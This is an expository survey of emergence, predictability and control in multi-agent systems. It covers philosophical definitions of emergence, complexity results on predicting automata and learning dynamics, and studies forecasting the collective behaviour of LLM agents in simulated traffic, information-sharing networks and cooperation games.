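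The LLM agents kept disturbing the traffic because each agent's decisions varied, even in similar conditions. Reducing the randomness setting from 0.9 to 0.1 barely weakened the waves, although Qi and Guan did not test a setting of zero. Lasting differences between drivers did not cause the waves. None of the 22 agents consistently drove faster or slower than the others across five runs, and when Qi and Guan gave the formula-driven cars different preferred distances, traffic settled at a steady speed.

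The differences may have only triggered the waves. Formula-driven cars stayed close to a steady speed even when Qi and Guan added large random disturbances, so the waves also needed something to make small differences grow. This may have been the LLM agents' usual response to the car in front. All the simulations already included slight random disturbances to every car, so LLM drivers that always made the same choice in the same conditions might have produced waves too, but the study did not test this.

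## What makes a collective behaviour emergent

Nobody programmed the simulated drivers on the ring road to produce waves of braking. Researchers usually call such behaviour *emergent*, but the word has several senses, and a behaviour can be emergent in one but not another. Some definitions describe the system itself, while others describe what an observer knows or expects. Under the observer-based definitions, a behaviour can stop being emergent when somebody explains it.

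A definition of emergence that included every property a whole has but its parts lack would be too broad. Chalmers (2002) notes in *Varieties of Emergence* that even file cabinets and decks of cards would then have many emergent properties.

### Weak and strong emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a narrower definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considers a system whose parts follow a definite rule. A *macrostate* is a property of the whole that consists of the states of its parts, such as the number of programs on server A. A macrostate is *weakly emergent* if it can be derived from the rule and the system's external conditions (the starting state, any outside influences and any chance events), but only by simulation. Simulating means applying the rule one step at a time, so looking twice as far ahead takes about twice the work.

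Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. A row of three living cells flips between horizontal and vertical forever, which anyone can establish by working out two steps. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows and throws off debris so irregularly that the only known way to tell whether it will ever settle down is to run it, and it does so after 1,103 steps.

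For Bedau, weak emergence is a fact about the system. If no shortcut exists, even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to simulate the R pentomino to learn its outcome. Finding a shortcut would show that the outcome had never been weakly emergent. The definition applies to one macrostate at a time, so a system can have some properties that are weakly emergent and others that are not.

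*Strong emergence* is much more radical. Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about the lower level, even in principle. This too would be a fact about the world, and explaining it would require new fundamental laws. Chalmers believes that consciousness is the only clear case. We have no reason to suspect that queues, server failures or market crashes involve such laws.

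Chalmers also uses the term "weak emergence", but for phenomena that are unexpected given the principles of the lower level. What is unexpected depends on the observer, and Chalmers calls this kind of emergence "a psychological property". In one version of the idea, a property is emergent if it is interesting and the system's designer did not aim for it. In an example from Douglas Hofstadter, an operating system becomes overloaded at around 35 users, although nobody chose that number. The limit might still be easy to derive. If each user needed 100 units of memory and the machine had 3,500, a single division would give the answer.

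### Surprise and misbehaviour

In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, made surprise part of a formal test. It has three conditions:

1. *Design*: a designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language.
2. *Observation*: an observer who fully understands the design describes the behaviour of the whole in a different language.
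3. *Surprise*: the observer cannot easily see how the local interactions cause that behaviour.

Ronald and colleagues accept that people are easily surprised, so their test is how hard the observer has to work to connect a system's rules with its behaviour. A robot that avoids obstacles and seeks walls ends up following walls, but it fails the test because anyone who knows those two rules can predict the result. Simulated birds that steer by three simple rules clearly passed in 1987, when a researcher first showed them flocking around obstacles. Ronald and colleagues suggest that the birds might no longer pass, because the technique has since become common in computer graphics. The birds' rules have not changed, so emergence in this sense depends on the observer.

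Jeffrey Mogul's *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006) called for research into unwanted emergent behaviour in software. He wanted engineers to classify such failures and their typical causes so that they could recognise and prevent them. The paper defines behaviour as emergent if no analysis at a level simpler than the whole system can predict it, which seems to make emergence a property of the system. The abstract uses a weaker criterion, that the behaviour is "not easily predictable" from the components, and whether behaviour meets it may depend on the analyst's skill and tools. A programmer's blog post, *Emergent (Mis)behavior* (2010), points out that Mogul leaves open whether emergence belongs to the system or reflects our ignorance.

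### Information that no part has alone

Another approach measures emergence from data. It builds on the idea that parts can provide information together that none of them provides alone, which is called *synergistic* information. For example, if two people each toss a coin, an observer must see both coins to know whether they match. Information is *redundant* if several parts each provide it, like two copies of a newspaper, and *unique* if only one part does.

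Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, apply these distinctions to a system's future. Let Xₜ be the states of all the parts at time t, and let Vₜ be a feature of the whole, such as the number of programs on A. The feature must add nothing for an observer who already knows the state of every part. It shows *causal emergence of order k* if

Un⁽ᵏ⁾(Vₜ; Xₜ′ | Xₜ) > 0,

where Un stands for unique information and t′ is a later time. In words, the feature helps to predict the system's later state in a way that no group of k or fewer parts could on its own. When the data come from observation rather than experiment, "causal" means only that the feature helps prediction. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has such a feature if and only if its parts hold synergistic information about its future.

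The full calculation is hard for large systems. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a simpler score:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ′) − Σ I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ′).

Here I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and the sum covers every part i. The score is positive if the feature provides more information about its own future than the total of what each part provides separately. The table gives the score for two programs choosing between servers A and B. The first row is a two-part version of an example by Rosas and colleagues.

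| How the programs behave | Feature | Bits from the feature | Bits from each program | Score Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They choose again every minute. Each server is equally likely for each program, but 90% of the time they stay together if they were together and apart if they were apart | Whether they share a server | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Each tosses its own coin once and never moves again | Number on A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
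| One coin toss places both, and they never move again | Number on A | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The programs in the second row act independently, yet the score is positive because neither program alone reveals the total. A positive score is therefore not enough to show that agents influence each other. The programs in the third row always act together, but the score is negative because either one reveals everything about the pair. Riedl and Rosas state that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundant information. They also warn that redundancy can make the score negative even when some synergy is present.

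In this approach, emergence is a property of a system's statistics, but the observer decides what counts as a part. Rosas and colleagues stress that the result always depends on this choice.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied these measures to groups of ten LLM agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group's numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or the others' guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. In some groups, the agents had only the basic instructions. In a second set, each agent also had a persona, and in a third, each had a persona and instructions to think about what the other agents might do.

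According to Riedl and Rosas's summary, the score for the group's error was significantly above zero, as was a separate measure of synergy between pairs of agents. One check accounted for behaviour persisting from round to round, which produced the positive score for the two programs that never moved. Telling agents to think about the others made the group's behaviour much more stable, while personas alone did not. Synergy alone did not predict success, so a group can be emergent in this sense and still do its job badly. Groups did better when their agents both took complementary roles and aligned with the shared goal.

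### Four cases

These definitions differ on whether behaviour that nobody intended counts as emergent. The table applies four of them to an oscillation, a case of crowding and two real failures.

| Case | Bedau: derivable only by simulation? | Ronald and colleagues: lasting surprise? | Mogul: unpredictable from any simpler level? | Rosas and colleagues: information no part has alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
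| Two servers with a delayed report | No, a formula gives the critical delay | Not for anyone who knows the formula | No, one equation for the average is enough | Depends on what counts as a part |
| LLM agents' synchronised requests | No, given one agent's responses | Probably not, as the agents had identical prompts | No, for the same reason | No, for the choice they share |
| Amazon race condition | No, a short argument reveals it | Only until someone lists the steps | No for the deletion, perhaps for the long recovery | Unknown, as one event gives no probabilities |
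| Flash crash | Plausible but unproved | Does not apply, as nobody designed the whole market | Probably | Unknown, as one crash provides little data |

The two servers are the clearest example of behaviour that nobody specified but that is still easy to derive. An engineer with the right equation could have predicted the swings before switching the servers on, so the swings are not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. But *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) calls this kind of behaviour emergent because it results from decisions that each seem reasonable locally. Both uses are legitimate, but only Bedau's depends on how hard the swings are to predict.

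For Rosas and colleagues, whether the total number of programs on A is causally emergent depends on whether the reporting service counts as part of the system. No single program reveals how many others are on A, so the total may help prediction in a way that no program can. But the reporting service already holds the total. If the service is a part, the total is not causally emergent, because Rosas and colleagues prove that a feature cannot be emergent if one part alone determines it.

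Whether the LLM agents' collective behaviour is emergent depends on the level at which the analysis starts. The only known way to find out how a model will respond to a report is to run it, so a single agent's behaviour may be weakly emergent from the calculations inside the model. But when sixteen agents with the same information always make the same choice, the group's behaviour is easy to derive from the agent's, because one agent's responses and the capacities of the two servers are enough to work out every round.

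Amazon's engineers could have found the race condition without simulating anything, by asking what would happen if an Enactor paused between its check and its write. The hours of recovery that followed are a better candidate for emergence, because problems in one service held up others, and examining any one service would not have shown how long the whole recovery would take.

The flash crash is the hardest of the four to classify. Bedau notes that predicting an open system requires advance knowledge of every outside influence, so such prediction is possible only in principle. Investigators disagreed about the causes of the crash even though they had detailed trading records, which makes a simple derivation seem unlikely but does not rule one out.

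Bedau's definition also includes uninteresting behaviour. Working out exactly which programs are on A in minute 500 may take a simulation, even if the list shows no pattern. Bedau accepts this, saying that weak emergence is the rule in complex systems and the challenge is to find the interesting cases. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, would narrow the definition by also requiring macrostates to be *algorithmically compressible*, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list can capture them. This would exclude a patternless list of programs but not a regular swing between servers.

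### Is "emergent" just a word for "unexplained"?

In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby suspects that weak emergence reflects the limits of current theories. On this view, behaviour is emergent only until somebody explains it. Traffic jams, for example, look emergent until someone adds the rule that fast cars have to brake when they cannot overtake slow ones, and more detailed models predict even jams with no visible cause. Students who reviewed Mogul's paper at Brown University had similar doubts. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, argued that programmers usually have an overall view of the system they are writing, so failing to foresee its behaviour is no different from writing a bug.

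The objection works against definitions based on surprise. In Ronald and colleagues' example of flocking birds, the label "emergent" became doubtful as observers learned more. The objection may also apply to Mogul's definition, although according to one of the student reviews, he warned against ruling out emergence just because someone can explain the behaviour.

Bedau's best reply is that weak emergence can remain even when everything about the parts is known. The rule of the Game of Life can be stated in two sentences, and the starting position of the R pentomino is five cells. Together they determine everything that happens, but someone who knows both may still have to work through 1,103 steps to find out what that is. Mathematicians have also proved that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary pattern in this game will ever stabilise. A feature can meet Rosas and colleagues'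 definition even if the observer knows the system's rule exactly, so that definition does not depend on ignorance either.

Rushby's point still applies to most actual claims of emergence. Bedau admits he knows of no proof that there is no shortcut for predicting the R pentomino's behaviour, and says that such claims usually rest on evidence, such as failed attempts to find a shortcut. Calling a group of LLM agents weakly emergent is a similar claim, which a better theory could overturn.

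### From safe agents to an unsafe group

Calling a failure emergent can also suggest that testing the agents could not have prevented it. The argument behind this has four steps:

1. Each agent behaved safely in every test, and each test involved one agent on its own.
2. In a group, agents also receive inputs that result from their interactions, and the tests did not include all of these.
3. Safe behaviour in a test does not guarantee safe behaviour with other inputs.
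4. The tests therefore do not guarantee that the group is safe.

LibreTexts' *War Stories* describes a computer network that illustrates the second step. Messages for everyone travelled up a tree of connections to a device at the top, which sent them back down. If someone unplugged a cable, a message would bounce off the open end and travel back up, looking like a new message although nobody had sent one. The devices, each following its rules, passed it to the top, the top device sent it down again, and this repeated as fast as the network could carry it.

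Testing agents in pairs does not establish how the whole system will behave. In Rushby's example, engineers verify that components A and B together have a desired property P, and that A and C together have another property, Q. All three together may still lack P, because C can affect how A and B interact, for instance by failing in a way that nobody considered. Rushby says this is why the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

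A group can fail even when every agent receives only familiar inputs. When nine agents all sent their last job to the larger server, each had good evidence that the server was working, and a tester checking any one of them would probably have approved its choice. The fault was that all nine made the same choice, so it was not present in any single agent. Rushby calls this kind of gap an *unanticipated requirement*, an important property of the whole system that nobody thought to check. Testing each agent on every possible input would still not be enough unless someone also worked out the combined effect of the agents' choices.

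The argument shows that the group's safety is not guaranteed, but not that the group is likely to fail or that nobody can predict what it will do. Bariach and Law made that last, stronger claim in the magazine *Noema* in November 2026. All four steps concern what a particular set of tests covered, and other methods may reveal what those tests missed.

The delayed servers are a counterexample to the stronger claim. Every program could pass every individual test and the group would still oscillate, so the argument's premises would hold, yet the formula for the critical delay predicts the oscillation. A tester could even measure the response strength, s, used in the formula by showing one agent a range of reports, without running the group. If the agents are alike and fit the Huberman-Hogg model, an s below 1 means that no delay can cause lasting oscillation. Individual tests can therefore support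 a conclusion about the group if they measure the right quantity and the tester knows how the agents interact.

The stronger conclusion also requires that no calculation, simulation or trial of the whole group could reveal its behaviour in time. Behaviour can be weakly emergent without meeting this condition. Bedau says that someone who knew the rule and all the external conditions could predict a weakly emergent macrostate with complete certainty by simulating it. Repeated runs can also reveal statistical laws, such as how often a random starting pattern in the Game of Life soon produces a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid. Trials can also help predict what LLM agents will do. Ezaki and colleagues watched twelve groups make the same sequence of requests, which gave them good reason to expect it from a thirteenth.

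## How far collective behaviour can be predicted

The question of whether a group of agents is predictable can be about any of four things: the group's exact state at a given time, whether it will ever reach a particular state (such as every agent using server A), its long-run statistics (such as average load), or the effect of changing something such as the delay or the number of agents. The table gives typical answers for three kinds of behaviour described earlier, assuming that the forecaster knows the rules.

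| Question | Regular cycle | Chaos | Metastable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state at a given time | Predictable far ahead | Predictable only up to the prediction horizon | "No change" is nearly always right, but misses the shift |
| Reaching a given state | Clear after one full cycle | Impossible outside the known range, otherwise often unclear | Likely in the end, at an unknown time |
| Long-run statistics | Predictable | Often predictable | The average wait can be predictable |
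| Effect of a change | Often follows from a formula | A small change may replace chaos with a cycle | A small change may shorten the wait greatly |

Some groups are harder to predict than the table suggests, even for a forecaster who knows every rule and the exact starting state.

### Rules that single out a state

In *On the Predictability of Coupled Automata*, Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1991) studied groups of identical automata, machines with a finite number of states. At each step, all the automata receive the same signal, 0 or 1, which a global rule determines from the number of automata in each state. Each automaton's next state depends only on this signal and its present state. Buss and colleagues call a group predictable if the work needed to compute every automaton's state after T steps grows no faster than some power of the number of automata, the number of states and the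 number of digits in T. Predicting the states a trillion steps ahead may then take several times as much work as predicting them a thousand steps ahead, but not a billion times as much.

Predictability depends on whether the rule singles out particular states. The rule "send 1 if any automaton is in state q₁" singles out q₁, while "send 1 if any state holds three or more automata" treats all states alike, so swapping their names would make no difference.

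Groups are easy to predict when the rule treats all states alike. Two automata that enter the same state receive the same signals from then on, so clusters of automata can merge but never split. The signal depends only on the clusters' sizes, so it can change only after a merger. In one of the paper's examples, four automata start in four different states. Two merge at step one and a third joins them at step three. The group then returns to the same arrangement every three steps, so its arrangement at step one million is the same as at step four. In general, if each automaton has K possible states, there are fewer than K mergers. Within K steps of each merger, either another happens or every cluster has entered a loop that no other cluster will enter. Simulating about K² steps is therefore enough to predict the group's arrangement at any time T.

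When the rule singles out a state, the signal can change without a merger, and Buss and colleagues used this to build a computer out of automata. Some states hold one of two possible numbers of automata, and one of these numbers represents a token. Tokens move round cycles of states until one reaches q₁, which changes the signal and completes one step of the computation. The time this takes determines how far the other tokens have moved, which determines what the computer writes in its memory and which instruction comes next.

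Predicting such a group of automata is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and a fast way to predict the automata would give a fast way to solve all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, no general method can predict the hardest cases much faster than simulation, although many individual groups may still be easy to predict.

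A rule can name a state without really singling it out. For example, "every state holds as many automata as q₁" means the same as "all states hold equal numbers". Buss and colleagues proved that the question of whether a rule really singles out a state is *undecidable*, meaning that no method can answer it correctly for every rule. Their proof uses rules that require the numbers of automata to satisfy an equation. Consider the rule "the numbers satisfy this equation, and two further states, q₁ and q₂, hold different numbers". If the equation has no whole-number solution, the rule is never true, so it does not single out any state. If the equation has a solution, the rule does single out states. A method for classifying every rule would therefore also show which equations have whole-number solutions, and mathematicians have proved that no method can do this for every equation.

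Useful control rules often single out a state. In one of Buss and colleagues' examples, a supervisor briefly cuts power to all machines whenever any of them enters a special state. However, prediction becomes hard only when both the number of automata and the number of possible states can grow. If either stays below a fixed limit, the group soon runs out of new arrangements and starts to repeat itself, whatever the rule. A program that remembers only which of two servers it is using has two states, while an LLM agent that keeps a long text memory has an enormous number.

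Predictability also depends on the order in which agents update. *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks* (2015) concerns networks where each agent adopts the majority view among its neighbours. If agents update in blocks, one block after another, predicting whether a particular agent will ever change its view is PSPACE-complete. If links are mutual and agents update either all together or one at a time, the network soon reaches a fixed point or a two-step cycle, so a short simulation is enough to predict the outcome.

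### Learning that can imitate any computer

In the earlier rock-paper-scissors model, players gradually made more use of moves that did better than average. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proved that in some two-player games, the same learning equation can simulate any *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

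Andrade and colleagues started from equations that other mathematicians had shown can simulate a Turing machine. The starting point represents a program and its input, and the path from that point enters a certain region if and only if the program stops with a certain output. They rewrote these equations as a model of competing populations, then turned each population into an action in a game. The players' changing probabilities trace a stretched and bent copy of the original path, so they too enter a certain region only if the program stops.

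Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program will ever stop. It follows that no general method can decide whether learning players will ever reach a given region. This matters for game theory because whether players converge to an equilibrium is a question of this kind. Andrade and colleagues note that the question may still be decidable for particular games.

An earlier paper, *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021), showed that for almost any smooth motion, there is a game that can approximate it for as long as desired. One game in the paper has 11 actions and exactly reproduces the Lorenz equations, a famous example of chaos. The players' choices in this game move chaotically, but their average *regret* approaches zero. Regret is the payoff they lose by not having used the best single action throughout.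 As in the rock-paper-scissors model, the players' long-run performance is therefore predictable even though their choices are not.

Real groups do not meet the premises of the undecidability proof. The proof requires a fixed number of probabilities to hold an unlimited memory in ever finer digits. Any random disturbance would wipe out the finest digits, and a real computer stores only a limited number of them. Like the deterministic committees of language models, any deterministic program with finite memory must eventually repeat itself, so in principle someone could check every state it reaches. This check may take far too long, which is the difficulty Buss and colleagues' result describes.

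The proof also needs a specially built game. Andrade and colleagues proved that the game needs at most about 10¹⁷ actions, and they expect that far fewer would be enough. Their equation assumes that players learn continuously. They proved that a step-by-step version can simulate any Turing machine for a limited number of steps, but left open whether it can do so indefinitely.

For a finite, noisy group, it is usually most useful to estimate the probability of reaching a state within a given time. Repeated simulations can do this unless the event is very rare. The theorem rules out a convergence test that works for every game under this learning equation, so practical tests have to rely on special features of a system, such as a contraction.

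Chaos and computational difficulty are separate obstacles to prediction. The blog post *butterflies and complexity theories* (2011) points out that a system can be chaotic even if no one has proved that its approximate future state is hard to compute.

### Unpredictable in detail, predictable in outline

A process is *computationally irreducible* if the fastest way to find its state after a million steps is to carry out all million steps. A property of a whole system is weakly emergent, in Bedau's sense, only if there is similarly no shortcut to finding it. Stephen Wolfram suggested that irreducible processes explain why complex systems are so hard to understand. In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) replied that people rarely need to know every detail.

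Researchers examined 256 simple cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a single summary value, and searched for a rule that could predict the summaries without using the individual cells. For every starting pattern, running the original automaton and then summarising the result had to give the same answer as summarising first and then running the new rule. This procedure, called *coarse-graining*, worked for 240 of the 256 automata.

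One of these, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Suppose we divide the cells into blocks of three and give a block the value 1 if all its cells are 1, and 0 otherwise. Under rule 146, three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row one step earlier. Those five must have come from seven, and the seven from nine. After three steps, a block therefore has the value 1 only if it and both neighbouring blocks had the value 1 at the start. We can therefore predict, without simulating the cells, that a run of ten such blocks will lose one block at each end every three steps and disappear after 15 steps.

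This summary ignores all the smaller structures, which make up most of the pattern. Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible either. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew only one of the 256 rules to be irreducible, rule 110, which can imitate any computer. One of their summaries of rule 110 correctly predicts that the pattern 01010 never appears after the start, but this is not very informative. They also described an artificial automaton that combines rule 110 with a simple rule, whose part is easy to predict on its own. Their work therefore shows that an irreducible system can have predictable features, but not that those features are the ones a forecaster needs. They did not know whether the 16 failures were due to limited computing power or to something deeper.

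### When an average agent is enough

The mean-field equations for two resources are also a form of coarse-graining, because they replace a long list of agents with one fraction. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, examined when this works for LLM agents. Itkin collected a few hundred to a few thousand answers from a model, fitted a simple formula to them, and used the formula to simulate groups of any size. The accuracy of a forecast based on a single average agent depended mainly on what the agents saw.

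If all the agents see the same signal, the forecast's error shrinks as the group grows, as in the earlier mean-field models. But if the agents belong to separate communities, and everyone in a community misreads the signal in the same way, the error shrinks only as the number of communities grows, not as each community gets larger.

Individual errors in reading a signal average out only if each agent's probability of working changes linearly with the signal it reads. Suppose that probability is 60% when an agent reads the signal as 8, 90% when it reads 10 and 100% when it reads 12. If the true signal is 10, but half the agents read it as 8 and half as 12, then 80% of them will work on average. A forecast based on the average reading would be 90%, which is 10 percentage points too high however large the group is.

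Itkin found this effect when the language model DeepSeek decided how much simulated households would work and spend. When each household misread the signal privately, increasing the number of households from 100 to 3,200 reduced the error in forecasting spending but not the error in forecasting work. The responses for work curved much more than those for spending. Itkin repeated the test with 13 sets of answers from models made by five companies. In 12 sets, errors averaged out when everyone saw the same signal but not when communities shared misreadings, and treating the communities separately corrected the forecast.

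Small errors in each step of a forecast can also build up. Suppose each step adds an error of up to one percentage point. If the system halves existing errors at every step, as a contraction could, the total error never exceeds two points. If it instead multiplies them by 1.5, the total could exceed 100 points after ten steps, which would make the forecast worthless.

A simulation may also produce an impressive match regardless of how its agents behave. In EconAgent, an earlier simulation of an economy with LLM households, output fell as unemployment rose, with a correlation of −0.918, which resembles a pattern in real economies. However, the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people working, and Itkin got a correlation of −0.998 from households that tossed a coin to decide whether to work.

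The correlation between unemployment and inflation depended on the agents' decisions and on the prompt. Asking DeepSeek to reason before answering changed it from −0.43 to −0.73, so a forecast made for one prompt may fail for another.

### Identical starts, different outcomes

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated 9,600 communities of 32 LLM agents. Each community spent eight rounds discussing a mathematical or political question with two possible answers. Each agent had its own expertise or personality and received messages from agents described to it as friendly or unfriendly.

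El and colleagues ran each setup four times, changing only the random choices the models made as they generated text. These runs often had different types of outcome. For example, one might keep its initial majority while another ended evenly split. No forecast based on the starting conditions could have been right for all four runs, so they also tried to predict how often each type of outcome would occur.

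They fitted a formula in which an agent chooses the first answer with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = g + aF + bU.

Here g is the agent's own leaning on the question. Each neighbour counts as +1 if it favours the first answer and −1 if it favours the second. F is the sum for friendly neighbours, U is the sum for unfriendly ones, and a and b measure the two groups' influence.

El and colleagues then simulated discussions of new questions with this formula, giving it only the agents' actual initial opinions. Its estimates of how often each of five types of group outcome occurred were off by an average of about three percentage points for mathematical questions and five for political ones. The largest error was about ten points. Forecasts of individual agents' opinions were much less accurate, scoring between 61% and 77% on a measure where random guessing scores 50%. The formula also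 overestimated how often individual agents changed their minds, but these errors largely cancelled out at the group level.

Most of these experiments used small models. In a test with 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the formula still outperformed the simpler methods the researchers compared it with.

### From one agent's answers to a thousand agents

El and colleagues fitted their formula to agents that were already interacting. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested agents one at a time and used the results to predict how networks of 1,000 agents would behave.

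Each agent saw a political post and the number of its contacts who had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. A few randomly chosen agents shared the post at the start. The others could decide again each time another contact shared it, and no agent could undo a share. All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small openly available model, with instructions to maximise engagement on a social media platform.

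Baumann and Starnini measured an agent's response by asking the model the same question 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts k, and number of sharing contacts m. The fraction of "yes" answers gave the probability p(m, k) of sharing. When a fifth of an agent's contacts had shared a post, the probability that the agent would share it was at most 1% if it had 10 contacts, and between 20% and 94%, depending on the post, if it had 100.

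Itkin found that GPT-4o became worse at recognising a slight majority as the list of opinions grew longer. The effect disappeared when the prompt included the totals. A measurement made with short lists could therefore give wrong predictions for large groups.

An agent with several sharing contacts has had several chances to share. The probability that it has done so by the time m contacts have shared is

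P(m, k) = 1 − [1 − p(1, k)] × [1 − p(2, k)] × … × [1 − p(m, k)].

For example, if an agent has a 10% probability of sharing after its first contact shares, 30% after the second and 60% after the third, the probability that it has shared by then is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 75%.

A mean-field equation then predicts how far the post spreads. In the simplest network, where everyone has k contacts, let c be the fraction of agents who share at the start and q the probability that a given contact eventually shares. Then

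q = c + (1 − c)A(q),

where A(q) is the average of P(m, k) when each of that contact's other k − 1 contacts shares with probability q. If the equation has several solutions, the smallest one gives the forecast, because the post spreads upwards from a few agents and stops at the first level that can sustain itself. For other networks, the equation averages over agents with different numbers of contacts.

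A post can spread suddenly if each new sharer leads more than one other agent to share it. If every agent has three contacts, an agent that receives a post from one of them can pass it on to the other two. When one of their three contacts had shared a post supporting gun ownership, agents shared it 82% of the time. Each new sharer would therefore lead to 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 more at first, and the post would spread widely from a small start. For the other three posts, the probability was at most 23%, so each new sharer would lead to fewer than 0.5 more and the spread would soon stop. In Baumann and Starnini's sparsest network, where agents had two contacts on average, the gun post spread from about 1.6% of agents to 73%. The reach of the other posts increased only gradually with the number of initial sharers.

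The predictions closely matched the full LLM simulations, including in how many initial sharers a post needed to spread widely, though two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. The predictions became much worse when Baumann and Starnini replaced the measured responses with an average that ignored the number of contacts. On networks where a few agents had very many contacts, the predicted reach of a post then differed from the prediction based on the full measurements by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points.

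Much of that error arose because the average gave equal weight to every number of contacts, however few agents had that number, so the rare agents with many contacts dominated it. More representative averages still gave errors of at least 2.9 points for every post and network. The simple average usually predicted too much sharing, but it underestimated the wide spread of the gun post on the sparsest network, so forecasters cannot correct it by a standard amount.

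Baumann and Starnini expected the full measurements to work because the agents' decisions depended only on the post and the two numbers they saw. The experiment tested whether those numbers were necessary, but real agents may also respond to who shared a post, what others wrote about it or what they remember. Measuring responses to the two numbers alone took about two million queries per post, and each additional factor would require more. With these measurements, researchers can forecast the effect of changing the network without further queries, provided they have tested the numbers of contacts that occur in the new network. Changing the post requires new measurements, and changing the prompt or the model probably would too.

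These agents had no memory and saw current counts, so the study did not test delay. In this model, delayed counts should slow a post's spread without changing its final reach, because agents never take back a decision to share and P(m, k) depends only on how many contacts have shared in the end. Agents choosing between servers can switch repeatedly, so delay can make them oscillate. It remains untested whether answers from single LLM agents can predict this oscillation, especially if agents respond differently when they know that a report is old.

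### Checking strategies before deployment

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, fixed the agents' strategies in advance. They had a language model describe a strategy for a game in plain language and then turn it into code. The code chooses between cooperating and defecting based on the history of the game, without calling the model again. Developers can read the code, test it and reject strategies that look dangerous before anyone uses them. The code also takes so little computation to run that the researchers could simulate groups of up to 256 agents.

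For each of three games, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies to serve the group and 512 to serve the agent itself. In the *public goods game*, players could contribute to a fund that benefited everyone. In the *collective risk game*, at least half of them had to contribute to prevent a disaster. In the *common resource game*, they could take a smaller or larger share of a stock that regrew, such as timber in a forest. Players knew how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not who.

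The researchers tested every strategy against all 5,461 histories that could arise in the first six rounds of a four-player game. Even such a thorough test may not predict behaviour in larger groups. In the common resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of selfish and group-minded agents. In groups of 64, even when all the agents were group-minded, the strategies achieved only about 50% efficiency, on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%).

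Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude chosen by users whose agents earned more. The table shows the average efficiency after the population settled into a stable pattern.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish agents came to dominate in all three games. The exact results depended on how strongly users favoured higher earnings, but the risk of poor outcomes was still greater in larger groups. Willis and colleagues describe their findings as "indicative of risks" rather than as precise predictions, partly because real users may stay with a familiar product even when others do better.

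Writing agents' strategies as fixed code makes the agents easier to predict, but it also changes how they behave. The code can respond only to the game's history, and only in ways the model set at the start. An agent that consults its model every round may change its approach when something unexpected happens, or it may misread the history and make a mistake the code would have avoided. Test results for the code therefore apply directly only to agents that run it.

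## What can be controlled, and at what cost

*Controlling* a group of agents means keeping it within acceptable bounds, which does not require forecasting its exact path. A thermostat can keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees even if nobody knows when the heating will next switch on. Similarly, the operator of the two servers might only need to keep each one at 60 users or fewer at all times. Prediction alone does not give control either, since an operator could perfectly predict the sixteen-minute cycle in the opening example without doing anything to stop it.

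Operators can try to change the delay, how quickly or strongly agents respond, or how similar the agents are. Each change has drawbacks, and several do harm when overdone.

### Fresher reports and calmer agents

The most direct remedy is to shorten the delay, but updates cost time, computing power or money. Ferguson and Kleinrock (2023), in *Optimal Update Times for Stale Information Metrics Including the Age of Information*, study the trade-off between acting on stale information and paying for updates. In a simple case, each update costs c, and the harm per minute from stale information is a times its age. With an update every Δ minutes, the average age is Δ/2, so the total cost per minute is

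c/Δ + aΔ/2,

which is lowest when Δ = √(2c/a). If updates become four times as expensive, the best interval only doubles.

In a group that can oscillate, the harm grows less smoothly with delay. With Youssefmir and Huberman's payoffs, the critical delay was 0.57, so cutting the delay from 0.65 to 0.50 would end the oscillations, but cutting it from 5 to 1 would not. Giving current information to about 35% of these agents would also be enough to stop the oscillations.

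If fresher reports are impractical, agents can reconsider less often. Halving the re-evaluation rate α doubles the critical delay, but the group then takes twice as long to recover from a disturbance.

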